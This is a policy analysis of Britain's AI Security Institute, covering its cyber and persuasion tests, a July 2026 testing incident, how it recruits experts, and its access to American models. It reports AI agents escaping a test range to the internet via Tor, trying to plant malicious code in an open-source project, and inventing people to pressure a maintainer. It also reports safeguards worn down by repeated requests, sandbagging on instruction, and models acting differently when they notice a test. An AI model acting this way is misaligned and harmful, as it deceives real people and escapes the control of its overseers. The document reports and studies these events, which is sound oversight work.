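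The testers also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

If that is right, a law that kept the most dangerous closed models under control would give defenders perhaps half a year before people could download similar models. That would help defenders repair old software, but it leaves little time to write new legislation. The models' safeguards did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied after a few more requests.

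Price also matters. A long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the price of one Claude Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the range, but an attacker can partly make up for that with more attempts.

The headline figure describes how long open models took to match closed ones released up to February 2026. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. A joint test with its American counterpart gives a partial answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading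 American models at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. If no open model matched Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, the gap would be at least eight months.

AISI's ranges also have no human defenders and no alarms, so a model that succeeds on one might fail against a well-protected bank. But many organisations are less well protected than a bank, and the comparison between models is fair because they all faced the same conditions.

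### Persuasion and elections

AISI has studied AI's influence on voters in large experiments. People gave their views on political issues before and after talking to a model, and researchers compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade had more effect than making it larger. Small open models trained this way could rival much bigger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

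AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and ran two randomised trials. Thirty-two per cent of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. In the trials, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount.

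The two results are compatible because the models in the first set of experiments were instructed to persuade, while people in the trials were looking for information. The danger therefore depends a good deal on who instructs the model, which supports regulating some kinds of use as well as the model. AISI acknowledged that other researchers had found larger effects on misinformation than it did. Outsiders can examine this research more easily than the cyber tests, because the persuasion experiments appeared in the journal *Science* and their methods are not secret.

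### The test that went wrong in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent working on a cyber range had reached the real internet and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. It had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

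The staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside their task 19 times, in 10 of the runs, without causing any harm that AISI could find. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the two models, because an agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

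AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which the public cannot do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not say for certain when an agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

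The incident is good evidence that the state can discover things companies have not reported, and AISI published its own mistakes in some detail. It is less reassuring about how AISI runs its tests. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and staff caught it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the test. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and plans an independent review by the evaluator METR. If Parliament requires companies to contain their tests, it would be sensible to hold AISI to the same rules.

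### The letter to the prime minister

AISI gave its most serious warning on 29 November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter's assessment to MPs the next day, and the Prime Minister's Office published all four pages that afternoon.

The directors were more confident about some points than others. They stated as fact that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They judged that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also said they believed AI's abilities "could" outpace human oversight and control, but that they were "highly uncertain". Burnham sounded more certain than the directors when he described a dangerous tipping point.

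They were firmest about safety methods. Current techniques have "significant limitations", they wrote, and there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still work on such systems, but nobody has shown that they will. A government that expects much more capable systems within a few years has to decide who should have to show it.

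AISI's published tests support the warning about safety methods better than the one about self-improvement. Its specialists have got past every system's safeguards, and two models that their developers had trained to behave well took harmful actions in July. Self-improvement is harder for AISI to measure from outside. It can test whether a model can do simplified research tasks, but it needs a company's internal records, such as those METR saw at Anthropic, to learn how much faster the company is working.

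Both supporters and opponents of an early law can cite the letter, and opponents can add that a law passed now might require safety techniques that turn out not to work. The sentence Burnham quoted gives no date or probability, so it cannot show how urgent a law is. It is a stronger argument for measures that would reduce the uncertainty, such as access to companies' internal records.

### Whether the findings change what companies do

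The best evidence that AISI's work makes models safer comes from developers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of a weakness that British and American government testers had found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report, write that AISI has found "dozens" of weaknesses in models before release.

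Those results are useful, and a company has little reason to invent them. But a company improves its own reputation by thanking AISI for finding a fault, and it chooses which faults to mention. Neither company reported postponing a release because of what AISI found, though repairs before launch may have added some days, and a company might delay a model without saying why. The public record shows AISI working as a skilled adviser whose suggestions companies often accept, but it doesn't show what happens when a suggestion would cost a company weeks of sales.

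It is also hard to know how much of the improvement in safeguards to credit to AISI. Companies were already adding protections, and other testers were looking for weaknesses. Measuring AISI's effect would require knowing which faults only AISI found and what each company would have done without its testing.

### What AISI publishes

AISI has become more open. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. So for its first two years Parliament and the public had to take much of its work on trust. The Trends Report gave combined results without naming models or companies. In 2026 AISI named models in its cyber evaluations and in its account of the July incident.

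AISI has disclosed least about safeguards. The Trends Report states that one leading system's safeguards held out for 10 minutes and another's for seven hours, but does not name the systems. A hospital choosing between them would want to know which was which. Withholding the names is reasonable at first, because identifying a weak system could attract attackers before the company has repaired it. That risk falls once the repair is finished, so AISI could publish the names after a fixed delay, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Companies might then be less willing to submit their models, but they would also have a reason to fix faults before the delay ran out.

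On 7 September 2026 Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI gave evidence that autumn, and a missed meeting isn't proof of secrecy. But MPs cannot judge whether voluntary testing is adequate unless the testers explain what they have and have not seen.

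### What a test can miss

AISI's tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has that ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold, more computing power or more time. AISI acknowledged that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on examples of a particular task), as a determined group can with an open-weight model.

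Short access makes this worse. Testers who have only a few days before a release may not have time for the two weeks of work that improved AISI's scaffold. Other people will keep working on the model for months after AISI finishes. In late 2024, scaffolds built outside the companies raised the success rate of the best models on a standard set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent. Developers also update models after release, so a good result may no longer hold a few months later.

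Ten runs are enough to estimate how often a model solves a task, but too few to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, ten separate runs have about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. With 122 runs, the number in the July exercise, the chance is about 71 per cent.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. It found no sign that models were doing this on their own initiative. No model wrote of such an intention in its reasoning, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. Models could sandbag when AISI told them to, and AISI's detection methods were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. These findings are a reason to be careful with reassuring test results. They date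 from 2025, and models have become much more capable since.

AISI's findings are a much better basis for warning about a model than for certifying it as safe. A government can reasonably act on a test that reveals a dangerous ability. It should be slower to tell the public that a model is safe because AISI tested it and found no dangerous abilities. A law that treated an AISI test as permission to release a model would rely on the tests to show that the model is safe, which is what they are least able to do.

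### What AISI gains from cooperation

AISI's work gives some support to the argument that companies show more to a research partner than to an enforcer. AISI can switch off a developer's cyber filters because it is, in its own words, "a trusted testing partner". If it could not, it would spend much of its time getting past the filters and learn less about what the model itself can do. Companies have also let AISI test safeguards before launch, when faults are easiest to fix.

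A law could require companies to provide a model without its filters, but it would be harder to make an engineer mention a worrying result that no official thought to ask about.

But even when companies cooperate, AISI often lacks the fine-tuning access it wants. A company can also disclose weaknesses it is ready to fix while withholding others, and AISI cannot tell how much it has missed. Access also depends on the White House, which cut AISI off from new models for 17 days in September and October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to rely less on testing before release, and to do more research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents.

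Parliament could keep much of the benefit by setting a legal minimum, such as access to a model without filters for a fixed number of weeks, and letting companies share more. The minimum would require some companies to share more than they do now, though others would share less.

The case for relying on voluntary cooperation alone is weakest when AISI's safety assessment differs from a developer's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee action in such cases.

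## Whether government can employ its own experts instead of consultants

AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, which is unusual in British government, where departments buy much of their technical expertise from private firms. Ministers who want to build expertise before they legislate and MPs who want a regulator both assume the state can recruit people who understand frontier AI and keep them long enough to be useful.

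Private firms supply expertise in several forms. A consultant advises on a defined project. A contractor temporarily fills a job inside the organisation, usually at a daily rate. A managed service provider takes over a whole function, such as IT support. Consultancy figures often leave out contractors and managed services, so a department can cut its consultancy bill while buying just as much outside help.

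### The argument against relying on consultants

In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, and Rosie Collington, then a doctoral student there, argue that heavy use of consultants weakens governments. People learn a job by doing it. If a department hires a firm to plan a new computer system, the firm's staff learn what works and take that knowledge to their next client. The department's own staff then know too little to write the next contract well or judge the work, so they hire the firm again. Radanović (2024), in *Book review*, repeats the book's central question of what happens to an organisation's brain when "someone else is doing the doing".

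Some of the examples are weaker than the argument they support. Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* links consultancies to France's slow start with Covid vaccines. By early January 2021 France had given 5,000 doses and Germany 316,000. But France also had cumbersome consent rules in care homes, and it had caught up with Germany by the autumn.

British officials who manage technology contracts provide better evidence. The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the former technology department, DSIT, drew on the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. Only 28 per cent thought they had enough people to monitor their suppliers properly, and only 40 per cent said suppliers performed as expected. Spending on managed services in 2023 exceeded the value of the contracts by over 50 per cent, partly because officials changed their requirements.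 The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) counted about 6,000 people in government's commercial jobs, but only 120 people focused on digital contracts at the Crown Commercial Service, the central purchasing agency.

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its A$440,000 fee for a report that contained false references generated by AI. An academic noticed the errors after the government had accepted and published the report. A government that hires a firm to assess a frontier AI model could also accept flawed work, with more serious results, because few outsiders would be able to check it.

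### The case for consultants

A department that needs an unusual skill for six months would waste money by hiring someone permanently, and the need might pass before a recruit arrived. A consultancy can supply a team within weeks, and the department stops paying when the contract ends. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) accepts these arguments for specialist and short-term work, but says departments should start by assuming their own staff are the best choice. Consultants and officials both told the auditors that consultants are less useful as extra staff in busy periods.

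The auditors also found that 86 per cent of officials surveyed thought consultants made a valuable contribution. Only about 50 people took part, and most were responsible for hiring consultants or worked in commercial teams, so they were partly judging their own decisions.

Officials told the auditors that one success was the mixed team of consultants and civil servants that set up the Building Safety Regulator, which checks plans for tall residential buildings in England. The regulator later became known for long delays in approving those plans. The delays had several causes, including a shortage of qualified inspectors, and may not have been the consultants' fault. But consultants who set up an organisation usually leave before anyone knows how well it works.

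Mazzucato and Collington want consultants to advise openly from the sidelines while officials stay in charge. The disagreement is mostly about which work a government should always be able to do for itself. Testing frontier models is a strong candidate, because developers release new ones every few months and the work never finishes. Several large consultancies would also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money by helping clients adopt those developers' models.

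### What outside expertise costs

DSIT estimated that the public sector spent £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. About £5 billion went on permanent staff and £14.5 billion on contractors, managed services and IT consultants. The average contractor cost £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for a permanent employee.

These figures are consistent. The review counted about 97,000 digital staff, 18 per cent of them contractors, or roughly 17,500 people. At £182,000 each, they would cost £3.2 billion, close to the 12 per cent of total spending that the review attributes to contractors.

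The comparison is not entirely fair, because contractors may have scarcer skills or do more senior work. The review found that technical architects, who design large computer systems, earned £30,000, or 36 per cent, less in the civil service than in private firms, which implies a private salary of about £83,000. A department could match that salary and still pay less than half the cost of an average contractor, before pensions and other employment costs.

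Departments hire contractors anyway because of staffing and budget rules. Limits on the number of civil servants stop managers from recruiting even when an employee would be cheaper, so a minister who sets a limit to save money can end up spending more. Managers can also charge some contractors' fees to capital budgets, which are easier to obtain than the day-to-day funding for salaries.

Recruitment is the other obstacle. Half of the civil service's campaigns to fill digital and data jobs failed in 2024, up from 22 per cent in 2019. AI skills are particularly scarce. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 70 per cent of government bodies said skills were a barrier to using AI. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the Commons, repeated both concerns a year later.

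### Whether consultancy spending has fallen

Labour promised to halve the government's consultancy bill. Ministers set targets of £550 million in savings for 2024-25 and £680 million for 2025-26, and later £700 million a year by 2028-29, according to City AM's *Government consultants pledge under threat as spending jumps*. Nobody can say with much confidence whether they are meeting them, because the government has no agreed figure for what it spends. The National Audit Office compared four sources that officials use for central government:

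| Source | 2017-18 | 2022-23 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | £0.94bn | £1.34bn | 43% |
| Departments' returns to the Treasury | £1.33bn | £1.36bn | 2% |
| Oxygen Finance, from published invoices | £1.49bn | £1.68bn | 13% |
| Jaggaer, from internal purchasing records | £1.40bn | £2.23bn | 59% |

The highest and lowest figures for 2022-23 are almost £900 million apart, which is more than ministers hope to save in any one year.

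The government says it beat its first target for consultancy spending. Trendall (2026), in *Consultancy spend*, reported that departments spent £910.6 million between July 2024 and March 2025, £602.7 million less than they had planned. Spending less than planned is easier than spending less than the year before, particularly if the plan was generous. Trendall's figures for the eight biggest spenders add up to £1.008 billion, more than the total for the whole government, though some of those figures may cover a longer period or a wider group of organisations.

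Other estimates are less flattering. GB News' *'No care for taxpayers!' Labour accused of 'losing grip' on consultant spending* reported that the Financial Times had found a fall of 14 per cent in the year to March 2025. The data company Tussell put the whole public sector's bill at £3.7 billion for 2024/25 and found that central government's spending rose by more than £150 million in Labour's first year (City AM's *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall’s consultancy habit* (2026)). The £3.7 billion includes spending by bodies such as local councils, which ministers do not control directly.

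Departments can also reduce their reported consultancy spending by renaming what they buy. The Public Accounts Committee warned of this risk, as Civil Service World reported in *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*. Dearden (2026), a minister at the business department, wrote in *Department for Business and Trade* that it moved £14.9 million from consultancy to professional services in March 2026 to correct an earlier mistake. That may well be true, but the money had still gone to outside firms.

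The government has since asked its internal auditors to check 15 organisations with large consultancy bills, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. It also postponed a civil service workforce plan, which MPs had wanted by May 2026, so that officials could take account of AI. In October, Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts despite Labour's pledge to cut* that the four largest accountancy firms had won more than £1.5 billion of public contracts so far that year, more than the year before. Contracts can run for several years and may cover other services, so this doesn't show that consultancy spending rose. It probably fell somewhat in 2024-25, but by much less than half.

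Even a real cut in consultancy spending would reveal little about a department's expertise, because the department could stop hiring consultants and be left with nobody who understands the work. In 2024 the head of the Cabinet Office linked a £400 million fall in consultancy spending to the hiring of several thousand digital specialists (PublicTechnology's *Growth in deep skills in digital and data has enabled £400m reduction* (2024)). Hiring specialists first, so that fewer consultants are needed, is the right order, but some of the fall might have happened anyway as work on the pandemic ended.

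### A specialist and a contractor over two years

Suppose a department needs one specialist for two years, and recruiting a permanent employee takes six months and costs £10,000. The department can hire a contractor at once for £182,000 a year, or recruit an employee at £61,000 a year and use a contractor until the employee starts.

| Choice | Contractor | Employee | Recruitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
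| Contractor throughout | £364,000 | £0 | £0 | £364,000 |
| Employee after six months | £91,000 | £91,500 | £10,000 | £192,500 |
| Employee after one failed search | £182,000 | £61,000 | £20,000 | £263,000 |

Recruiting is much cheaper, even if the first attempt fails, and would remain so at considerably higher pay. Paying an employee £145,000, the top of the range AISI advertised in 2025, would bring the second total to £318,500 before any extra pension costs. A contractor with such scarce AI skills would probably also charge more than average.

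The result changes if the work lasts only six months, because the permanent employee would arrive as it ended. It also depends on the contractor and the employee being equally good. The contractor would have to get nearly twice as much done to be as good value as the employee who starts after six months.

Savings from replacing suppliers can be modest. Koopman (2026), in *HMRC claws back £1m cutting ties with outside tech suppliers*, reported that the tax authority had cut its contractor costs by £1 million a year, roughly the cost of five or six average contractors, after replacing a decades-old outsourcing arrangement.

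### Management consultants in English hospitals

The best-known British evidence on whether consultants improve public services comes from hospitals. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (2018), Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues compared what 120 English hospital trusts spent on management consultants from 2009/10 to 2012/13 with two measures of each trust's efficiency. One was the Reference Cost Index, which compares a hospital's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments.

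NHS trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. Each £100,000 in fees was associated with about £900 in extra costs, according to *Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests*. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants, so its extra costs were about £10,600 on top of the fees. Consultancy spending had no significant effect on patients' ratings of their care (University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*).

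A loss of £10,600 is tiny for a hospital. The more important result is that the average trust did not gain. The Management Consultancies Association has said that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend (Policy & Politics' *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (2018)). At that rate, the average trust would have gained £7.2 million a year. However, a third of the heaviest users, about ten hospitals, did become moderately more efficient.

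Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a hospital in trouble is more likely to call in consultants. The researchers tested whether earlier spending on consultants predicted later inefficiency, and concluded that the consultants were the cause. That makes it less likely that hospitals hired consultants because they were already inefficient, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Managers might see a financial crisis coming and hire consultants before it shows up in the costs. Advice on a new building or computer system might also take more than four years to pay off. Only an experiment that assigned consultants to some hospitals at random would settle the question, and no one has run one.

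Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues later found, in *The management consultancy effect* (2022), that hospitals that used consultants tended to use more of them afterwards. That fits Mazzucato and Collington's account of dependence, though a hospital with lasting problems would also keep asking for help. Neither paper is about technical specialists, and a contractor who tests software does very different work from a consultant who recommends a new management structure.

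### Attempts to build expertise inside government

The Government Digital Service, founded in 2011, is the most successful example in software. Its website GOV.UK replaced 1,882 government sites within three years of its launch in 2012. The team wrote the software itself. It had strong support from Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, who let it block departments' technology spending. Maude moved to another job in 2015. Mike Bracken, the service's first head, resigned that summer after four years, and several senior colleagues also left.

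The service then struggled with Verify, a scheme for proving identity online. Ministers wanted 25 million users by 2020, but Verify had only 3.6 million in February 2019. DSIT blamed the limited reach of central digital teams on uneven funding, a narrow focus on central government and a lack of lasting senior support. GOV.UK survived the departures, so the service had kept some of its expertise. But without a powerful minister, it had more difficulty getting departments to cooperate.

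In May 2020 Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, agreed to lead the Vaccine Taskforce for six months, reporting directly to Boris Johnson. Her team brought together industry specialists, civil servants and military staff. By the end of the year it had agreements with seven vaccine developers, and on 8 December Britain became the first country to give a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial. The team had a single goal and plenty of money, and ministers accepted that some of the vaccines it bought would fail.

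Short appointments suited the taskforce because its work was expected to end. Bingham later complained that the government had let the expertise disperse, and in 2022 ministers merged the taskforce into other organisations. AISI has copied the taskforce's directness and use of outsiders, but it will need testers for as long as companies keep releasing models.

The Government Consulting Hub was meant to replace consultants directly. It opened in May 2021 with 70 to 100 staff, who advised departments, and closed about 20 months later, in January 2023. Quin (2023), in *Government Consulting Hub*, told Parliament that the hub had cost £5.5 million in total and that departments had saved an estimated £4.3 million by using it instead of outside firms. It recovered its costs from departments through fees and a yearly levy.

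Officials have given inconsistent reasons for closing the in-house consulting hub. The National Audit Office attributes the closure to cuts in civil service numbers. A minister told Parliament that the hub's work was becoming part of departments' normal business (Parallel Parliament). The Cabinet Office's top official later admitted that an in-house consultancy had proved "too difficult" (Dunton, 2024, *Chisholm admits in-house Crown Consultancy project was 'too difficult'*). If the estimate of savings was right, closing the hub to reduce civil service numbers made government's advice more expensive.

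Similar units have lasted elsewhere. Germany's state-owned consultancy began in 2008 and has more than 900 staff. Australia's began in 2023 and had 32. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that earlier pools of British officials often failed because they were too small, or because managers could not justify keeping people idle between projects. Once those people were assigned work, they were as hard to move as anyone else. A large consultancy avoids having idle staff by selling to many clients, and Germany's unit is big enough to do something similar.

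The Incubator for AI, set up in late 2023, hires engineers to build tools for civil servants. One tool, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. In its first live use, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish Government consultation, it identified nearly the same themes as officials did. Ministers estimated that it could save £20 million a year. Consult worked because officials had a repetitive task and a way to check the results. Another tool, Redbox, which helped officials search and summarise documents, became less useful once departments could buy commercial assistants that did the same. The engineers still learned from building it what to look for in those products. There are no good public figures on how long the incubator's staff stay.

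The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency has relied on training instead of recruiting established experts. Since 2015 it has done most of its digital work itself, and all its junior software engineers come through its own apprenticeships and other programmes. It is based in Swansea, where it competes for staff with fewer technology companies than it would in London. Training is slow and would not produce a frontier AI researcher, but it could supply many of the engineers who run the tests.

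### How AISI recruits

Civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which can take months. People often start work at AI companies a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked for help from the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can exempt appointments from open competition.

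The commission gave AISI "class approvals", which let it appoint a limited number of people to agreed types of job without applying for permission each time. Candidates must still pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports the appointments to the commission, which publishes the names of the most senior appointees. The commission raised the limit after the pilot went well and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

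AISI also pays more than most of government. In 2025 it advertised jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, much of it as an allowance for technical skills on top of an ordinary civil service salary. AI companies advertise research jobs in London at well over £200,000, plus shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has still attracted excellent people. Early access to new models and the chance to influence policy are probably part of the reason, so recruitment would also suffer if companies or the White House cut off that access.

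The exemptions are temporary, however. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month appointment for AISI's head of testing in April 2025. Someone on such a contract has to win a permanent post through open competition, get an extension or leave. If everyone were on a two-year contract, AISI would have to replace or reappoint half its staff every year. Ordinary digital teams in the civil service lose 6 to 15 per cent of their staff a year. Some turnover is useful in a field that changes this quickly, but it takes months to learn how to get the best performance from a model, and people who leave take that skill with them. AISI could help Parliament judge the problem by publishing how long its technical staff stay and where they go next.

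### Movement between AISI and AI companies

AISI hires from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. People who have worked at an AI company know what its internal tests look like and which questions its staff would prefer to avoid. But they may also trust former colleagues too readily or still own shares in the company.

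Staff who expect to leave for a company have a different conflict of interest. A tester on a two-year contract might soften a report to please a future employer, although finding a serious flaw is also a good way to impress one. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a company job has changed any of AISI's findings, but AISI keeps many of its results confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it had.

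Government rules can delay or restrict the jobs civil servants take after they leave. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of how those rules apply to senior officials and special advisers. A long ban on working for AI companies would deter the people AISI most wants to hire, since many of them will go back to the industry. Paying leavers to wait would be fairer. Six months' pay at a salary of £145,000 would cost £72,500 per person, or £1.45 million a year for 20 leavers. That is a small part of AISI's budget, and the government could limit the paid wait to people who had tested their new employer's models. Simpler protections would also help, such as banning staff from holding shares in the companies AISI tests and having a second person review each serious finding.

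AISI also uses outside firms. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, worked with specialist testers such as the security company Trail of Bits, and AISI has since hired the British AI company Faculty. Using outside firms is sensible when a test needs rare knowledge, and AISI, unlike many departments, has the expertise to judge the results. But Faculty also sells AI systems to public bodies, so AISI has to check its suppliers, as well as its own staff, for conflicts of interest.

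### Whether other regulators have the skills

Under Britain's sector-based approach, regulators make most decisions about AI, but they offer neither the pay nor the prestige of AISI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, which the Commons technology committee called clearly insufficient. If the 19 regulators that ministers wrote to in January 2026 had shared the money equally, each would have received about £526,000, slightly less than the cost of three average contractors for a year.

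Larger regulators can hire more experts from their own budgets. Ofcom said in 2024 that it had about 60 AI experts. Smaller regulators have to compete for a few senior people. In January 2026 the water regulator, Ofwat, filled its post of director of data through a 24-month exemption from open competition, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026). The Cabinet Office was offering up to £163,000 at the time for a director to promote AI across departments (Dunton, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026). Public bodies that bid against one another raise salaries without increasing the number of experts.

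Most regulators don't need all of AISI's skills. A medicines regulator has to know whether an AI diagnosis tool works on patients, and its knowledge of clinical trials is a good start. It needs help mainly when a fault lies in the underlying model, and AISI could lend it a specialist for those cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, so ministers would have to pay for extra staff for this work. A shared team would be less likely to sit idle than the Institute for Government's earlier examples, because it could test models for AISI whenever no regulator needed it.

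## Whether a British law would cost access to American models

AISI can examine an unreleased American model only if the company shares it and the White House doesn't object. Ministers' main argument against a British law is now that it would put this access at risk, along with the public's use of the newest models. This is a prediction about what companies would do, so it can be compared with what they have done elsewhere.

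### Reynolds's interview and Byrne's reply

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told a conference in Doha that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before selling them. Metreweli compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and as a result "lost access to the frontier models". He thought having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

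Reynolds also made a security argument, reported by Business Quarter, that a law meant to slow AI down could leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with the risks. This argument has some merit, since government experts already use frontier AI to find weaknesses in departments' software. Officials had a narrower worry, according to the Guardian's account, which Constantin cites, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator.

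Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but a company can decline them and sell elsewhere. So the two men disagree more about which terms a company would refuse than about Parliament's powers.

Burnham's conversations with AI companies suggest they may be less hostile to rules than Reynolds fears. The prime minister told MPs on 30 November that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and had picked up from some people in the industry "that intervention is needed" (Byrne). They may have had international rules in mind, which would bind their competitors too.

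### Public use and AISI's early look

Reynolds and the officials worried about different kinds of access. Companies earn money when the public uses frontier models through apps, subscriptions and cloud services, but they earn nothing directly from giving AISI early access.

If Britain lost public access to new American models, firms and hospitals would have to use older ones or open-weight models. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of what they would lose. The gap may be wider in other kinds of work, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which would rule them out for some users.

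If AISI lost only its access to models before release, the public would notice nothing at first. AISI could still test a model as a paying customer once it was on sale, but it would have to test with the developer's filters on, and it would find faults too late for the company to fix them before launch.

A law could make AISI's access to American models more secure but British customers' access less so. If Parliament required companies to let AISI examine their models as a condition of selling in Britain, a company that wanted British customers would have to comply. A company that decided the British market wasn't worth the trouble would stop selling there and end AISI's access too.

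### The 17-day interruption

The American government had been tightening its control over new models for months before the change affected AISI. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). In June President Trump ordered a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said the process would not become a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

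That month the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export control rules, and the company revoked access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, said the arrangement was functionally equivalent to licensing but had no explicit authority from Congress.

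According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, AISI had been the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In September, however, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, said it was available only to some American organisations, and did not give it to AISI. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

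On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Politico reported that the reason was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the request was justified "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

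The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision, so developers could again give AISI their models before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the first report, so the interruption was longer.

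Britain lost this access without having passed any law, so not regulating the companies doesn't guarantee it. AISI's reputation didn't protect it either. In June, foreign customers had also lost access to two of the leading models because of a decision in Washington unrelated to British regulation.

A British law would not necessarily have done better. The White House's request was not an order, but the June directive had shown that the government could follow up a request with export controls. Almost any American company would have risked a British fine to avoid those controls.

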